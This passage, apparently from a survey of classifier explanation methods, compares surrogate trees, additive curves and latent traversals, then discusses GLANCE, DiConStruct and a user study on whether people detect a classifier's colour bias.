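The additive surrogate does well here because the two colours rarely occur together. If the classifier required both colours, the best additive fit would be $-0.01 + 0.1r + 0.1c$, which explains only 18% of the variance. Its predictions never exceed 0.19, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would reject every image but still agree with the classifier on 99% of them.

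The size of each contribution also depends on the images. For a red object, red's contribution equals 1 minus the share of cyan floors. If half the floors were cyan, red would contribute 0.5 instead of 0.9, even with the same classifier.

### What the traversals show

DISSECT needs no labels for the factors. One of its two traversals turned the object red, and the other turned the floor cyan. Either change makes the classifier accept an image it had rejected. A careful reader could infer that each colour is sufficient for that image, but DISSECT does not output this as a rule.

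In the reverse direction, a reader could easily miss that the classifier rejects an image with both colours only if it loses both, because a random sample of 50 images has about a 60% chance of including no image with both.

Traversals also leave the boundaries of each colour unclear. When a floor turns from green to cyan, readers can see that cyan works but not whether the neighbouring hue would too, whereas the tree built on labels gives the exact hue.

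The tree, however, can only use recorded factors. If the auditor's labels left out floor colour, the tree would consist of one test, for a red object, and would agree with the classifier on 91% of images. It would wrongly reject the 43,200 images with a cyan floor and no red object. A larger tree would not help, because none of the recorded factors distinguishes those images from the ones the classifier rejects. The auditor would know that something was missing but not what it was. A traversal in which the floor turns cyan would show that it was floor colour.

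| | Tree on labelled factors | Additive curves on labelled factors | Latent traversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | Inputs described by readable features | Inputs described by readable features | Images and, in DISSECT, the number of directions |
| Access to the model | Outputs | Outputs | Usually outputs and gradients |
| Form of the answer | A chain of tests ending in a class | One curve for each feature | Series of altered images |
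| Is the rule for combining features stated? | Yes | Only as a sum, unless the surrogate has interaction terms | No |
| Measure of success | Fidelity and size | Fidelity, usually as squared error | Effect on the output, realism and distinctness |
| Typical omission | Features that nobody recorded | Interactions, and features that nobody recorded | How the changes combine, and features that the generator cannot draw |

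A surrogate gives a complete rule based on features chosen beforehand, although its fidelity holds only for inputs like those used to measure it. Latent methods can reveal candidate features but don't give a complete rule. An auditor can first use traversals to discover that floor colour matters, then label the floor colour of each image and grow a surrogate decision tree that uses those labels as inputs. 3D Shapes already includes the labels, but someone has to produce them for real photographs.

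### GLANCE: a generator with a causal graph

GLANCE, introduced by Kori and colleagues in 2022, distils a classifier into a generator and then builds a causal graph of the generator's factors. The generator takes the classifier's hidden features for an image, with a little noise added, and reconstructs the image from them. One loss trains the generator to match the original image closely, and another trains it to preserve the classifier's prediction.

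Some of the factors have labels, such as the thickness, slant, width and brightness of handwritten digits. A further loss makes particular latent numbers follow these labels and pushes the unlabelled latent numbers towards directions at right angles to each other. The user therefore specifies some of the factors used in the explanation, and the method finds the rest.

To build the graph, GLANCE changes factors one at a time:

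1. It raises or lowers factor $i$ by 1 and generates the altered image.
2. It passes this image back through the classifier's feature layers and calculates all the factors again.
3. It compares the new values $\hat l$ with the old values $l$. If the average of $(\hat l_j - l_j)/(\hat l_i - l_i)$ over many images exceeds a threshold, it draws an arrow from factor $i$ to factor $j$.
4. It removes arrows that represent only indirect effects. Suppose thickness changes width and width changes brightness, so that step 3 has also drawn an arrow from thickness to brightness. GLANCE sets width directly to the value it reached when thickness changed. If brightness takes the same value as before, the arrow from thickness to brightness is unnecessary.

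Kori and colleagues tested the graphs on four sets of altered digits whose causal relations they had set themselves. In one set, for example, making a digit thicker also made it brighter, while in another, brightness affected thickness. They scored each graph by subtracting the number of wrong arrows from the number of correct ones and dividing by the number of arrows in the true graph. They compared GLANCE with methods based on LiNGAM and GES, two standard algorithms for inferring causal graphs.

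| Causal relations in the digits | GLANCE | LiNGAM-based | GES-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness affects brightness | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Brightness affects thickness | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Thickness affects slant | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Four linked factors | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

These scores measure how well GLANCE recovers the relations in the dataset. They don't show that the relations matter to the classifier, which might recognise a digit without using its brightness. Kori and colleagues criticise other methods for being more faithful to the dataset than to the classifier, but these scores don't rule out the same fault in GLANCE. For the red-or-cyan classifier, a correct graph would have no arrow between object colour and floor colour, because the two are independent in the images. It would not contain the classifier's rule that either colour is enough.

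For single images, GLANCE applies LIME to the latent factors to estimate how much each one contributes to the prediction. Kori and colleagues measure faithfulness by the mutual information between an explanation and the latent factors, and report 0.97 for GLANCE, 0.92 for DeepLIFT and 0.22 for ordinary LIME. GLANCE was likely to score high on this measure because it calculates its explanations from the factors it has learned.

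The second test used a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces, with ten labelled attributes such as a beard or a smile. Nobody knows the true causal relations between these attributes, so Kori and colleagues assumed a simple graph and selected attributes that seemed unrelated to one another. They also struggled to generate high-quality counterfactuals. The experiment shows that GLANCE can run on photographs, but it is weak evidence that the graph is correct.

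### DiConStruct: a causal model over labelled concepts

*DiConStruct* (2024) starts from a complete vocabulary. The user supplies labelled concepts and a graph of which concepts affect one another and which affect the classifier's score. The surrogate then learns how strong each effect is. In its simplest form, it calculates the score as

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\,\sigma^{-1}(\hat c_k)\Big),$$

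where $\hat c_k$ is the estimated probability that concept $k$ is present, $\sigma^{-1}$ turns a probability into a logit, and $\sigma$ turns the total back into a probability. The sum covers the concepts with an arrow to the score. Each concept's own probability comes from a similar sum over the concepts that affect it, plus a term that a neural network estimates from the input. This term represents whatever the other concepts do not explain.

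The surrogate is trained to match both the classifier's score and the concept labels. An optional loss makes the neural network's terms independent of one another. If they were dependent, an unrecorded cause might be affecting several concepts, and changing one concept in the model would give misleading results.

For the red-or-cyan classifier, the concepts would be "red object" and "cyan floor", each with an arrow to the score. Suppose the surrogate gives a concept a probability of 99% when it is present and 1% when it is absent, so the logits are 4.6 and −4.6. With $b = 4.6$ and both weights equal to 1, the score is 1% with neither colour, 99% with one and almost 100% with both, which is very close to the true rule. But no choice of $b$ and weights could reproduce a classifier that accepts only images with exactly one of the colours, because adding the second colour would have to cancel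 the effect of the first.

A more flexible version can represent such interactions because its weights change from input to input. The table gives the fidelity of both versions on two neural networks, one that recognises warblers in bird photographs and one that detects fraudulent purchases. Fidelity here is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two scores.

| Surrogate | Warblers | Fraud |
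|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, fixed weights | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| DiConStruct, varying weights | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Concept model without a causal graph | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Neural network without concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |

The varying weights match the classifier much more closely, but the surrogate calculates them partly from the very score it is meant to reproduce. A near-perfect match is therefore weak evidence that the concepts explain the classifier. The fixed weights are a fairer test, but their 94.3% fidelity on warblers is less impressive than it looks, because only 12.6% of the birds are warblers. If the classifier's scores were close to 0 or 1 and mostly correct, a surrogate that always returned 0 would have a fidelity of about 87%.

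The surrogate often misidentified the concepts themselves. On the birds, it had seven concepts to identify, including a black eye and a bill shorter than the head. It was right about 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common value of each concept would be right about 66% of the time.

Fidelity is also of little use in choosing the causal graph. The experiments used graphs from three causal discovery algorithms and a trivial graph in which every concept affects the score directly and none affects another. With fixed weights and no independence loss, fidelity on the birds ranged only from 92.8% to 94.3%, and the trivial graph reached 93.8%. A user who wants to know whether one concept affects another needs other evidence, such as knowledge of the subject.

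Supplying the labels takes considerable effort. For the fraud data, analysts labelled 2,643 transactions with concepts such as "suspicious device" and "good customer history". A set of random forests learned from most of these labels and then labelled the rest of the roughly 500,000 transactions. The forests were imperfect, with an average AUC of 75.7%, so the surrogate learned from partly wrong labels.

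One advantage of explaining a separate black-box model here was that it caught more fraud than a concept model trained to make the predictions itself. *DiConStruct* reports that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the black-box network caught 63% of the frauds and the concept model caught 47%. This result goes against Rudin's expectation that readable models will match complex ones on tables with meaningful features, although the noisy concept labels may account for some of the difference.

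### Whether people find a classifier's biases

Users may not need either kind of explanation if they can learn as much by looking at inputs and predictions. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking people to work out which attributes a classifier used, which the user studies of extracted trees and StylEx did not do.

The dataset consists of synthetic images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. The animals differ in the position of one pair of legs, but in a narrow range of positions either animal is equally likely. In that range, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a classifier could do better by using colour. The shape of the blocks is also correlated with the animal, but it doesn't help to distinguish them in the ambiguous cases. Background colour and posture are unrelated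 to the animal.

To find out what the trained classifier used, Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of the predictions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. The figures for shape and background are close, but only changes in shape pushed the score in a fairly consistent direction. They therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

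Each participant saw one of three explanations, all based on 50 images:

- The baseline was a grid of ordinary images in five columns, sorted from those the classifier was very certain were one animal to those it was very certain were the other.
- The counterfactuals were rows of generated images in which one animal gradually turned into the other.
- The concepts were groups of images with highlighted regions. An algorithm had found them in the classifier's hidden layers without labels.

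The classifier was an invertible network. It turns an image $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$ and scores them with a linear function that has weights $w$. Running the network backwards from $z + \alpha w$ produces the counterfactual

$$\tilde x = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w),$$

whose score is higher by exactly $\alpha\, w \cdot w$. The classifier is thus its own generator, which removes the risk that a separately trained generator distorts the explanation.

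Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people with academic degrees through an online platform and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants watched three training videos, passed comprehension tests, and then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Explanation | Participants analysed | All attributes | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
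|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Baseline grid | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Overall, the difference between the counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant ($p = 0.441$). The counterfactuals were significantly better for legs and colour and significantly worse for the background, although these comparisons were not preregistered. For an auditor looking for a hidden bias, the improvement on colour from 59.2% to 82.3% may matter more than the overall score.

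The comparison may slightly favour the counterfactuals. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 participants whose written answers were copied or showed that they had badly misunderstood the task, including 18 of the 80 who saw counterfactuals but only 9 of the 80 who saw the grid. If the counterfactuals caused some of the confusion, the exclusions removed people who would have lowered the counterfactual group's score.

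The errors about the background arose because the counterfactuals changed it very slightly. Of the 21 participants who mentioned the change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and nine thought the change too small to matter. According to a second network trained to measure each attribute, the background changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.662 for leg position, 0.624 for block shape and 0.440 for colour. Block shape changed more than colour even though colour had more influence on the classifier, so the size of a visible change was not a reliable guide to importance.

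The participants who saw concepts did worse than chance. They expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighted regions often covered the whole animal. A highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or posture mattered. About 81% wrongly judged the background to be relevant. These concepts were unnamed and shown as highlighted regions, and named concepts like those in DiConStruct might work better.

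Many people also looked for a rule without exceptions. Some rejected colour because they had seen both red and blue animals of each kind, and most of them missed the colour bias. A surrogate tree or curve could have expressed the bias as a tendency, but the study did not include one.

The researchers used artificial images and chose the biases themselves, so the scores may not carry over to photographs. The 2025 user study of rules for language-model judges likewise found little gain in understanding over a baseline explanation. Sixt and colleagues published their study materials and estimate that comparing one new method with the grid would cost about £1,400, so expense is a weak reason to omit such a test.
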